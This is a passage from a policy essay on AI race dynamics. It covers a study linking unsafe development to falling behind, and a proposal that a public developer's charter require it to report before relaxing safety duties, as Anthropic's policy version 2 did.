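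A developer that cannot cut its precautions adds none of this pressure in the model. A real one might add some, since its rivals could fear that the government would favour it with chips or contracts. The bigger danger is that the government relaxes the developer's duties when the developer falls behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to falling behind. Its analysis also considers developers who must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe. If the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, the only stable outcome is for everyone to be unsafe. Between 52% and 92%, everyone being safe and everyone being unsafe are both stable outcomes, so it matters what each developer expects the others to do.

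Once a legislature had spent billions on a developer, it would be under pressure to waive some tests so that the developer could catch up with Google. The public would then have paid for another ordinary competitor close behind the leader, the position that does most harm in the race model. Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, if the company lowered its safeguards because of a careless rival, it was to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and make the case for regulation to the US government. A charter could help by requiring the same of a public developer before it relaxed any duty. The legislature that received the developer's report could then impose the duty on the rival as well, which Anthropic never could.
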